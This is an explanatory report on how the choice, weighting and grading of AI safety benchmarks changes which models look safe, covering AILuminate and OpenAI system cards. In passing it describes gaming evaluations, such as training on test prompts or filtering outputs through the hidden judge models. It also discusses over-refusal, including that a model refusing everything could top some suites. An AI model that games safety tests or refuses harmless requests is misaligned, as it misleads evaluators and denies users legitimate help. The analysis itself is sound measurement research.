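A rule that is hard to manipulate by training on the tasks may still be open to manipulation through the choice of tasks. If an evaluator can shrink the suite to a single task, any model that comes first on that task wins under every rule in the table above. But if one model beats another on every task in the pool, no selection or weighting of tasks can reverse their order under any of these rules, though training can.

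Which tasks an evaluator would need to include or drop to favor a model depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. Suppose model A beats model B by 40 points on one task and loses by 5 points on each of seven others. A wins under the arithmetic mean, so an evaluator who prefers A only has to include that one task. Under pairwise majority, B wins by seven tasks to one, and the evaluator would have to drop all seven to make A the winner.

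Pairwise majority has the opposite weakness, because it counts a small lead as much as a large one. If A leads by a tenth of a point on five tasks and trails by 20 points on three, A wins. An evaluator could exploit this by adding tasks on which the preferred model is barely ahead. Mean win rate has the same weakness, since a tiny improvement can move a model past many rivals with similar scores.

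Mean win rate also depends on which models are compared, as average ranks did when Llama-2 was added. Under the arithmetic mean, adding a model never changes the order of the others. HELM, a major evaluation project that also runs the HELM Safety suite, originally used mean win rate because its tests had different scales. In 2025, its new HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depended on the set of models and partly because small score differences could affect them too much.

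Adding near-copies of a task is a simple way to bias the result under any of these rules, since each copy gets its own vote. This can also happen by accident. Two of the 19 image tasks that Dehghani and colleagues studied use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes giving similar tasks less weight so that adding copies has little effect. But somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity, and models can respond quite differently to two tests that look alike.

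For most purposes, the arithmetic mean over a fixed set of tasks is a reasonable default, mainly because readers can understand it and a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are included. Where developers are likely to train on the tests, mean win rate or pairwise majority is a useful second ranking. Publishing every model's score on every task matters more than the choice of ranking rule, since readers can then apply other rules and select other tasks themselves.

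### From ability to safety

All these studies rank models or methods by performance, and safety rankings could behave differently. A model that does better on one reasoning task usually does better on others, which limits how much an evaluator can gain by choosing tasks. But safety tests can conflict, since a very cautious model does well on tests of harmful requests and badly on tests of over-refusal. The balance between those two kinds of test could therefore decide which model looks safest. If a suite consists mostly of similar harmful requests, though, changing which requests it includes might barely affect the ranking.

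The ranking results may also understate the problem for safety verdicts that depend on a pass mark. Choosing easier tasks can lift even the lowest-ranked model over the mark without changing the ranking, as the extra questions did in the earlier example based on China's standard.

Training on the test is also harder to judge in safety evaluations. A model that has memorized the answers to reasoning questions may not reason any better, but one that has learned to refuse a test's harmful requests does refuse them, and it may also refuse similar ones. Evaluators would need new prompts to measure how far the improvement extends.

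The most direct way to measure how task selection affects safety rankings is to repeat the SuperGLUE exercise with safety tests. Researchers would need published scores for the same models on several safety benchmarks, so that they could rank the models under every possible selection of benchmarks.

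## Eight public safety benchmarks: how the mix of tests changes which model looks safe

The more safety tests differ in how they rank models, the more an evaluator can change the overall ranking by choosing among them. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 language models on eight public safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Two benchmarks are nearly interchangeable, while another tends to rank the same models in reverse. Anyone who averages these benchmarks is partly deciding how strict a model should be, perhaps without realizing it.

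### Scoring models like exam candidates

A plain percentage counts every question equally, even though some questions are harder than others and some hardly separate strong candidates from weak ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates these differences from the pattern of answers. In the version used here, the probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

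1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models on either side of that difficulty. Suppose one model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of a prompt and another's is one unit below. If *a* is 2, their chances of giving the rewarded answer are 88% and 12%. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answers reveal much less about which model is which.

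"Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answers a benchmark rewards. Most of these benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, but OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits to explain why some scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If all eight benchmarks measured a single trait called safety, one factor would have explained most of the variation.

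### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table shows where each benchmark fell among them. It leaves out 188 prompts that had no usable answers or gave the same result for every model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Refusal strictness |
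| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Avoiding over-refusal | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, in reverse |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | 817 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Contextual harm |
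| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | 200 | Contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement). Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, although AHB and TruthfulQA have a correlation of −0.56.

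Five of the benchmarks have the same stated purpose, testing whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread across all three factors. A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to how it will rank models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 53 models and a much wider set of benchmarks. Rankings usually agreed across tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, but different refusal tests often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were close to unrelated.

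### Near-copies as hidden weight

Suppose an evaluator averages HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard equally, so refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones each count for half the score. The evaluator then adds SORRY-Bench to make the suite broader. With three equally weighted benchmarks, refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score. Because SORRY-Bench ranks models much as HarmBench does, adding it makes the suite only slightly broader but shifts the score in favor of strict models.

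This resembles malapportionment, since one trait gets more representation than another without anyone defending the difference. It is harder to spot than unequal district populations, which a census shows at once, because finding out that two benchmarks nearly duplicate each other requires results from many models. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* points out that some earlier corrections for duplicates lose their guarantees when copies differ even slightly, as real benchmarks always do.

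Duplication also has benefits. Replacing HarmBench with SORRY-Bench would change the ranking much less than replacing it with TruthfulQA, so an evaluator has little to gain from choosing between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. More prompts on the same trait also make its score less noisy. Evaluators can correct for duplication by averaging similar benchmarks first and then deliberately choosing a weight for that average.

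### A strict model and a lenient one

Leaving out over-refusal favors strict models even more. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models for both kinds of mistake. Their published results for five small models on OR-Bench, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, are enough to compare two suites. The first has one harmful-request test and one over-refusal test, and the second adds two more harmful-request tests. The scores in the first two columns are real, but the last column is illustrative because it assumes that a model would get the same score on all three harmful-request tests.

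| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Average with one harmful-request test | Average with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 88.3% | 59.3% | 73.8% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70.3% | 99.7% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.7% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 100.0% | 90.5% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

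DeepSeek-R1-7B beats Airavata-7B by 11 points in the first suite and loses by more than three in the second. Their order reverses once harmful-request tests make up more than about 69% of the weight. Both suites are defensible, because an evaluator might weigh the two kinds of mistake equally or might argue that helping with a crime is three times as bad as refusing a harmless question.

The mix of tests has much less effect on which model ranks first, because Qwen-2.5-7B handles both harmful and harmless requests well. It comes first as long as harmful-request tests have between about 2% and 98% of the weight. Falcon-3-7B overtakes it only when over-refusal tests have almost no weight, and DeepSeek-R1-7B only when harmful-request tests have almost none. No weighting can put Llama-3-8B ahead of Qwen-2.5-7B, which is better on both measures.

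Evaluators will face such reversals more often if the trade-off is common, but the evidence on how common it is conflicts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions. Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal tests rank models in nearly opposite orders. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between the two kinds of mistake across their 21 models, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found the same across 72.

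Differences between the models probably explain part of this. Some weak models, such as Airavata-7B, often make both mistakes, and some good ones make neither, which hides any trade-off among the rest. Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found a strong trade-off across seven models between resisting harmful tasks and recognizing harmless behavior (−0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). Even without a general trade-off, a suite with no over-refusal test unfairly favors any model that refuses too much.

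### Over-refusal tests that barely count

An over-refusal test has little effect on a ranking if every model gets nearly the same score on it. HELM Safety weights its five tests equally. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for six leading models of that year. Their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, while their scores on XSTest, which covers over-refusal, ranged only from 0.95 to 0.99. HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's average of 0.98 and Grok-4's 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.91, but without HarmBench both would have averaged about 0.98.

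The same thing happens in range voting, where a voter who gives every candidate nearly the same score has little influence. This unequal influence can be fair, because HarmBench may be where the models really differ. But readers who see five equal weights could easily conclude that over-refusal affected the ranking as much as harmful requests did.

XSTest is only partly a test of over-refusal. It pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* explains, so a very cautious model loses points on the harmless prompts and gains them on the unsafe ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, places XSTest beside several tests of harmful requests. Scores in the report ranged from about 78 to 94 on XSTest and from about 16 to 100 on one of the jailbreak tests.

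The scoring formula can hide excessive caution too. R-Judge, a benchmark Wang and colleagues examined, tests whether models can identify unsafe actions in records of AI agents' behavior. About 53% of the records are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right about 53% of the time, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models the researchers tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

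### What most of the pool leaves out

Balancing the available tests cannot make up for risks that hardly any of them cover. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, often by generating attacks automatically. Five examine problems known from other machine-learning research, such as how a model handles unfamiliar data. Only two look for entirely unforeseen behavior. About two-thirds of the benchmarks test a single exchange, although many people use AI systems in long conversations.

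Evaluators usually choose from a small share of the published safety benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% also rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which count mild and serious failures the same. The three-factor analysis has the same limitation because it starts from answers marked 0 or 1.

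Some benchmarks do measure severity. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer against its prompt's checklist of harmful content, with a weight of 1 for generic information, 2 for help that makes a crime easier to carry out, and 3 for the most dangerous details. If a checklist has one item at each level, an answer with only the generic information gets a risk score of 1/6, and one with only the most dangerous details gets 3/6. These scores are more informative than counting both answers as failures, but the evaluator has another set of weights to choose. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity give a principled reason for their levels.

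### Changing the judge's instructions

A model's score depends on the instructions given to the judge that grades its answers, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 HarmBench prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way. Some told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, while others told it to give an overall verdict. Half described the judge as an experienced safety expert.

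The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24 points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only two points. Most of the variation came from small changes in phrasing rather than from the judge's method or persona. With the method and persona fixed, rewording moved DeepSeek V3's rate by as much as 20 points.

The effect also depended heavily on the type of harm. The rate changed by almost 40 points for copyright prompts and not at all for harassment prompts. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so an evaluator who left them out would probably get much steadier scores, but from a different suite.

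Rankings were much more stable than scores. Zhang compared the 12 rankings, one for each set of instructions, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Ignoring ties, that means two rankings put about 94% of pairs in the same order, so they typically differed on at most one of the 15 pairs among six models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it.

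Models in the middle of the ranking changed places more easily. Zhang checked the result by randomly resampling the prompts, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in most of the resamples. MiniMax M2 ranked above GPT-4.1, but those two swapped places in about half of them. When Zhang also varied which language model acted as judge, the average agreement between rankings fell to 0.74.

The wording of the judge's instructions therefore affects a ranking mainly when models are close, but it can determine whether a model reaches a pass mark. If a model needed safe answers to 80% of prompts, DeepSeek V3 would pass under some instructions and fail under others. Zhang's experiment doesn't show which instructions are right, because nobody checked the disputed answers by hand. Switching to a better judge may not resolve this either. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026)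 compared seven automated judges on disguised harmful requests in Chinese, and none was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms.

### Separate scores and the choice of factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct traits separately and justify the weights in any combined score. Separate scores would solve the problem of near-duplicate tests, because adding another test like HarmBench would make the strictness score more precise without giving strictness more weight relative to truthfulness. They would also stop a high score on one trait from hiding a low score on another.

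Lee and colleagues show why it helps to report over-refusal separately. Most of the models they tested gave less harmful answers to disguised harmful requests in Korean than in English. But the models also refused more of the matching harmless requests in Korean, in some cases roughly twice as many, so part of the apparent safety improvement was greater caution.

Somebody still has to choose the factors, and the statistics do not determine how many there are. In the eight-benchmark study, some standard criteria gave three factors and others gave two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two. Smaller studies may not identify any. Wang and colleagues had complete results for 18 models, and the same kind of analysis supported no factors.

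The factor names may also be inaccurate. The truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The contextual harm factor may partly reflect the grading method, because the two benchmarks behind it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that the researchers graded by matching strings of text. Desai and colleagues' data give a reason to suspect this, since a shared scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than a shared subject was.

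A more basic limitation is that factor analysis can find only traits that the chosen benchmarks measure and on which the models differ. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had left out OR-Bench-Hard, high strictness would have seemed to have no drawbacks. If every model were equally willing to help with some kind of fraud, prompts about that fraud would not contribute to any factor, even though they revealed a serious danger. The choice of benchmarks could then skew the result, just as the choice of weights can.

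A statistically consistent score is not necessarily a good measure of safety. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score then measures strictness consistently, but a model that refused every request would come first.

Factor scores can also hide detail. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 refused 97% of its biological research prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts and 57% of those about predicting protein structures. A single strictness score would average out such differences, much as a table of results by language can hide a failure on one hazard.

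Separate scores are still an improvement, because outsiders can test a choice of factors more easily than a hidden set of weights. If they have every model's answers to every prompt, they can add or drop benchmarks and see whether the same factors appear. The most useful separation is between how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which evaluators can report without factor analysis. The people who choose or approve the model can then decide how much each mistake matters.

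## AILuminate: who sets the hazard categories and the pass marks

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model on each of 12 kinds of harm and gives it an overall grade. MLCommons publishes its category definitions, its pass marks and its rule for the overall grade, so anyone can work out when a different category boundary would change a model's grade. In the 2024 prototype, a boundary could decide the overall grade by itself. In the current version, boundaries mostly affect the category grades, although the number of categories still influences the overall grade.

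### From 13 categories to 12

A few members of MLCommons' AI safety working group drafted the prototype's categories over ten weeks. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, they reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and took suggestions at weekly meetings. They settled on 13 categories but wrote tests for only seven: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, hate, and suicide and self-harm. They combined 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", with 32 templates to produce 43,090 prompts. Hate accounted for 63% of the prompts, largely because its templates repeated the same requests for different protected groups.

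Every prompt was supposed to fit exactly one category, so the group needed rules for borderline cases. Making a chemical weapon comes under indiscriminate weapons, but encouraging someone to use one comes under violent crimes. This approach left a gap, because many requests about weapons of mass destruction involve terrorism, but none of the group's weapons prompts did. Redistricting can't leave voters out this way, because a house near a boundary still has to be in one district or the other.

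*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories and tests all of them. Elections, a separate category in the prototype's taxonomy, became part of specialized advice, along with health, finance and law. Three suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons randomly drew a practice set and an official set from them, each with 1,000 prompts per category. If elections had stayed a separate category, it would have had its own 1,000 prompts in each set and its own grade. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* shows that version 1.1 still has 12 categories. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the wider family of AILuminate benchmarks now has 59,624 prompts and has been used to grade 109 models.

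The working group chooses the hazards by consensus. Anyone can join, but most participants are researchers and engineers. The organizations involved include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models MLCommons graded in its first round of results. This is a little like legislators drawing their own districts. But these companies compete with one another, and universities and nonprofits also take part, so a hazard category drawn to help only one company would probably meet resistance. The companies could still share an interest in lenient marks, though nothing in the published record suggests that they acted on one. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period and that the prompts and guidelines follow American cultural norms.

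The benchmark also leaves out bias, long conversations and expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular model. It doesn't penalize over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would get the top grade. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark that uses the same hazard categories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

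### Prompts that developers cannot see

MLCommons published all the prototype's prompts but keeps the official set secret so that developers can't train on it. It also hides which models grade the answers, because a developer could use them as a filter and earn a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that a tenth of the practice set was public and the rest was available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

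Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from regrouping the official results, as journalists did with the votes of November 2026. Outsiders could regroup results from the practice set instead. Because both sets come from the same pool, a model should score about the same on each unless its developer has tuned it to the practice prompts. But outsiders would have to supply their own judge, which might give different grades.

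### How answers become grades

In version 1.0, grading takes five steps:

1. Several language models together label each answer as violating the guidelines or not.
2. For each category, MLCommons calculates the percentage of violating answers. An answer counts toward the category of its prompt, even if it is harmful in some other way.
3. MLCommons divides this percentage by a reference rate. The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. In each category, the worse of the two sets the rate.
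4. The resulting ratio determines the category grade, except that the top grade depends on the percentage itself.
5. For the overall grade, MLCommons pools all 12,000 answers and repeats the calculation.

The prototype used similar marks but set the overall grade differently, making it equal to the model's lowest category grade. The working group chose this rule to avoid overstating a model's safety.

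| Version 1.0 grade | Violating answers | Prototype grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | Low risk | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Moderate-low risk | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Moderate risk | Similar to the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times | Moderate-high risk | 2 to 4 times |
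| Poor | 3 times or more | High risk | More than 4 times |

A model with 3.5 times the reference rate would get the second-lowest grade under the prototype's marks and the lowest under the new ones.

The working group preferred relative marks because a figure such as 5% unsafe doesn't by itself show whether the risk is high or low, and it had little evidence for choosing fixed cut-offs. It also considered grading models by rank, but a safe model could then get a bad grade just because others were safer. The reference method guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn "Good" or better overall, so the standard is achievable. But if those systems improve, another model can drop a grade even if its answers stay the same.

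The method also sets different marks for different harms. In the prototype, the reference rate of unsafe answers was 3.0% for sex-related crimes and 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons, so a model reached "High risk" at about 12% unsafe answers on sex-related crimes but at 1.2% on weapons. A stricter mark for weapons makes sense, but the method based it on how rarely the reference models gave unsafe answers to weapons prompts, not on how dangerous those answers were.

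Small differences in grade can also be due to luck. Suppose the reference rate in a category is exactly 1%, and a model's true rate is also 1%. It should give about ten violating answers to 1,000 prompts and earn "Good". With 15 it would fall to "Fair", and with five it would rise to "Very Good". Chance alone would move the grade up or down about one time in seven. Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by the automated judge matter more, and they warn that the margin of error can span several grades. When people checked 660 answers that the prototype's judge had flagged as unsafe, they agreed that only 358 were unsafe.

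### Merging two categories

The prototype kept child sexual exploitation separate from other sex-related crimes. Each category had 2,050 prompts, so the effect of merging them is easy to calculate. The prompt counts and the two reference rates below are real, but the model's unsafe answers are invented.

| | Child sexual exploitation | Other sex-related crimes | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,050 | 2,050 | 4,100 |
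| Reference rate | 0.9% | 3.0% | 1.95% |
| Unsafe answers (invented) | 78 | 25 | 103 |
| Model's unsafe rate | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Ratio to reference | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Prototype grade | High risk | Moderate-low risk | Moderate risk |
| Grade under version 1.0's marks | Poor | Very Good | Good |

The merged reference rate assumes that the same model set both original rates. If different models did, the ratio could be as high as 1.7, which is still "Moderate risk" in the prototype but "Fair" under the new marks. If the model's other five categories were "Moderate risk" or better, the merger would raise its overall prototype grade from "High risk" to "Moderate risk". Someone could defend the merger by saying that child sexual exploitation is a sex-related crime, but the merger would hide the model's most alarming weakness.

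In version 1.0, the same merger would change the category grades but not the overall grade, which pools the prompts regardless of category, as in the earlier example of 100 prompts. Category boundaries set before anyone writes the prompts can still affect the overall grade, because every category gets 1,000 prompts.

Suppose the reference rate is 1% in all 12 categories, and a model gives violating answers to 9% of weapons prompts and 1% of all others. It gives 200 violating answers to 12,000 prompts, or 1.67 times the reference rate, and earns "Fair". Now suppose MLCommons had combined weapons with violent crimes and given the new category 1,000 prompts, half on each subject. The model would give 150 violating answers to 11,000 prompts, or 1.36 times the reference rate, and earn "Good". Only the number of weapons and violent-crime prompts has changed. This resembles malapportionment, since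 a subject with fewer categories has less weight in the total.

Pooling can also hide a very bad result in one category. If the reference rate is again 1% in every category, a model that gives 60 violating answers about weapons and none about anything else has a total rate of 0.5%. It would be "Poor" on weapons and "Very Good" overall. Under the prototype's rule, its overall grade would be its lowest category grade.

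### Iowa's 99 counties

Geographers have studied how boundaries affect statistics for decades. In 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor compared the Republican share of the 1968 vote in Iowa's 99 counties with the share of residents over 65. Across the counties, the correlation was a modest 0.35. They then merged the counties into larger zones and recalculated it. Some of their maps had six zones, including the congressional districts each party had proposed, and a computer generated thousands of other groupings.

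With 72 zones, at least 45 counties would still be separate zones, yet the correlation ranged from −0.58 to 0.93. Depending on how the counties were grouped, places with more older residents could appear much less Republican or much more Republican, although the voters and their votes stayed the same.

These were extremes, however. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* points out that the correlations clustered at or near the original county-level figure. A random grouping would usually have given a reasonable answer, but someone who searched through the groupings could have found almost any answer.

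Openshaw and Taylor called this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into a zoning effect, which comes from redrawing boundaries while keeping the number of areas about the same, and a scale effect, which comes from merging or splitting areas. Washington, D.C., was 69% non-white in the 2000 census, but the unweighted average of its 27 zip code areas was 56%. Similarly, an average of hazard-category scores can differ from the score over all prompts if the categories have unequal numbers of prompts.

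Merging has a more limited effect on violation rates than on correlations. If a model has rates of 2% and 6% in two categories, its rate in the merged category must lie between them. But its merged grade can fall outside the range of its two separate grades, because the reference can come from a different system in each category. Suppose one reference system has rates of 1% and 3% in two categories, and the other has 3% and 1%. The worse system in each category sets the reference, so the reference is 3% in both, and a model with 3% in each earns "Good" twice. If the categories have equal numbers of prompts, both reference systems average 2% after a merge. The model, still at 3%, has 1.5 times the reference rate and earns "Fair". A model could likewise be "Good" in every category and "Fair" overall.

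Wong recommends reporting the range of results that different boundaries produce. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* recommends choosing one set of boundaries for a theoretical reason, or comparing several sets as a second-best option. MLCommons could do both with little extra work, since it already has the models' answers. It could explain why it groups elections with medical advice, for instance, and publish the grades each model would get if the two were separate categories. Ghosh and colleagues already suggest that future versions might group results by other characteristics, such as the type of user or jailbreak.

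### Laws and company policies as sources of boundaries

Evaluators can also take their categories from documents that other people wrote. AIR-Bench 2024, another safety benchmark, draws its categories from government regulations and AI companies' policies. The main advantage is that these texts exist before the test, so an evaluator who follows them can't easily move a boundary after seeing where a model fails. Readers can also check the categories against the originals.

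But laws and policies reflect the priorities of whoever writes them. China's standard, for example, includes incitement to subvert state power among its 31 risks. The developers whose models the benchmark tests write the company policies, which may cover legal and commercial risks more thoroughly than dangers to the public. The evaluator also has to decide which documents to include and how finely to divide them into items. If a regulation lists ten kinds of fraud and mentions biological weapons once, giving each item equal weight would make fraud count ten times as much as biological weapons.

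The difference from AILuminate is also smaller than it seems. One of the prototype's criteria for including a hazard was that countries widely treat the activity as a crime, and the working group reviewed industry policies and community guidelines. Outside documents make the choice of categories easier to trace, which is valuable, but someone still has to justify the boundaries and weights.

### When one failure outweighs many

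AILuminate gives every violation the same weight, however serious. Judges assess specialized advice only on whether it includes a suitable warning, not on whether it is accurate. An answer that correctly states when the polls open, but has no disclaimer or link to an official source, therefore counts against a model as much as working instructions for making nerve gas.

Violations don't need to be weighted equally, as voters do. Counting them equally implies that the two answers above are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. A better measure would account for how often people make each kind of request, how often the model complies, and how much damage the answers could do. Ghosh and colleagues don't attempt this, and they state that their categories describe hazardous content, not the risk of actual harm. However, they suggest replacing the pass-or-fail labels with a graded scale.

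Nobody knows the right weights precisely, but a rough judgment is sometimes enough. Suppose one model gives 40 answers that lack a disclaimer, and another gives 10 answers that would help someone build a chemical weapon. With equal weights, the second model looks four times safer. The first is safer if a weapons answer is more than four times as bad as a missing disclaimer, and most people would probably put the ratio far higher.

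Weights still allow good results elsewhere to make up for a dangerous failure. The prototype's rule prevented this, because no model could get an overall grade above its grade in its worst category. But the rule treated all categories alike, and it would become harsher with more categories. With 12 categories of 1,000 prompts each and a reference rate of 1%, a model whose true rate matched the reference would have nearly a two-in-three chance of falling to "Fair" or worse in at least one category by luck alone.

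A reasonable compromise would pool most categories but cap the overall grade at the worst result in a few severe ones, such as indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. With three such categories, the chance of an undeserved "Fair" would fall to about 23%. With 4,000 prompts in each of them instead of 1,000, it would be below 1%.

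## Developers' own safety reports: which results are published

A developer reporting on its own model can change the tests with each release, whereas MLCommons tests every model in the same 12 categories. Readers often have no other results to compare with the developer's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

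Results differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. The organizations had probably often run the test differently. GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the audit, because its software matched benchmark names correctly only 77.4% of the time in a manual check. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance variation.

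Few results reported by only one source concern developers' own safety claims. That source is often a leaderboard or another third party independent of the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that only the developer had reported a result in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents.

That last figure offers limited reassurance because the results come from public leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers. The collection therefore probably contains few of the private tests that fill developers' own reports, which nobody else can run without the prompts. In 180 cases where both the developer and a third party had reported a result, the developers also gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the third parties gave about 17% of them.

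### Three OpenAI system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September. All three include difficult conversations drawn from real use, harmful requests that combine text and images, medical questions, simulated conversations about mental health, and factual errors that users had flagged. The main changes to the other tests, with OpenAI's reasons, were:

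| Card | Change | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Dropped two image tests, on illicit behavior and planning attacks | Other tests cover these harms |
| GPT-5.5 | Replaced a jailbreak test with one whose attackers adapt over several turns (a change made before GPT-5.4) | The new test is harder |
| GPT-5.5 | Suspended two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning | Faults in the grading |
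| GPT-5.5 | Adjusted medical scores for the length of the answer | Long answers can inflate scores |
| GPT-5.6 | Merged the "hate" and "harassment" categories | They overlapped |
| GPT-5.6 | Renamed "violence" as "gore" | To separate it from requests about violent crime |
| GPT-6 Astra | Dropped two prompt-injection tests | Recent models had saturated them |
| GPT-6 Astra | Added tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users | To measure these behaviors better |

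A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Connectors, one of the two prompt-injection tests, was saturated, with the three GPT-5.6 models scoring between 99.9% and 100%. On the other, Search and Function-Calling, they scored between 89.7% and 94.6%, which leaves room for improvement. Astra may have scored much higher, but OpenAI didn't give its score when explaining why it dropped the test. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left out a score near 100% or one that showed a weakness, such as the 91% scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

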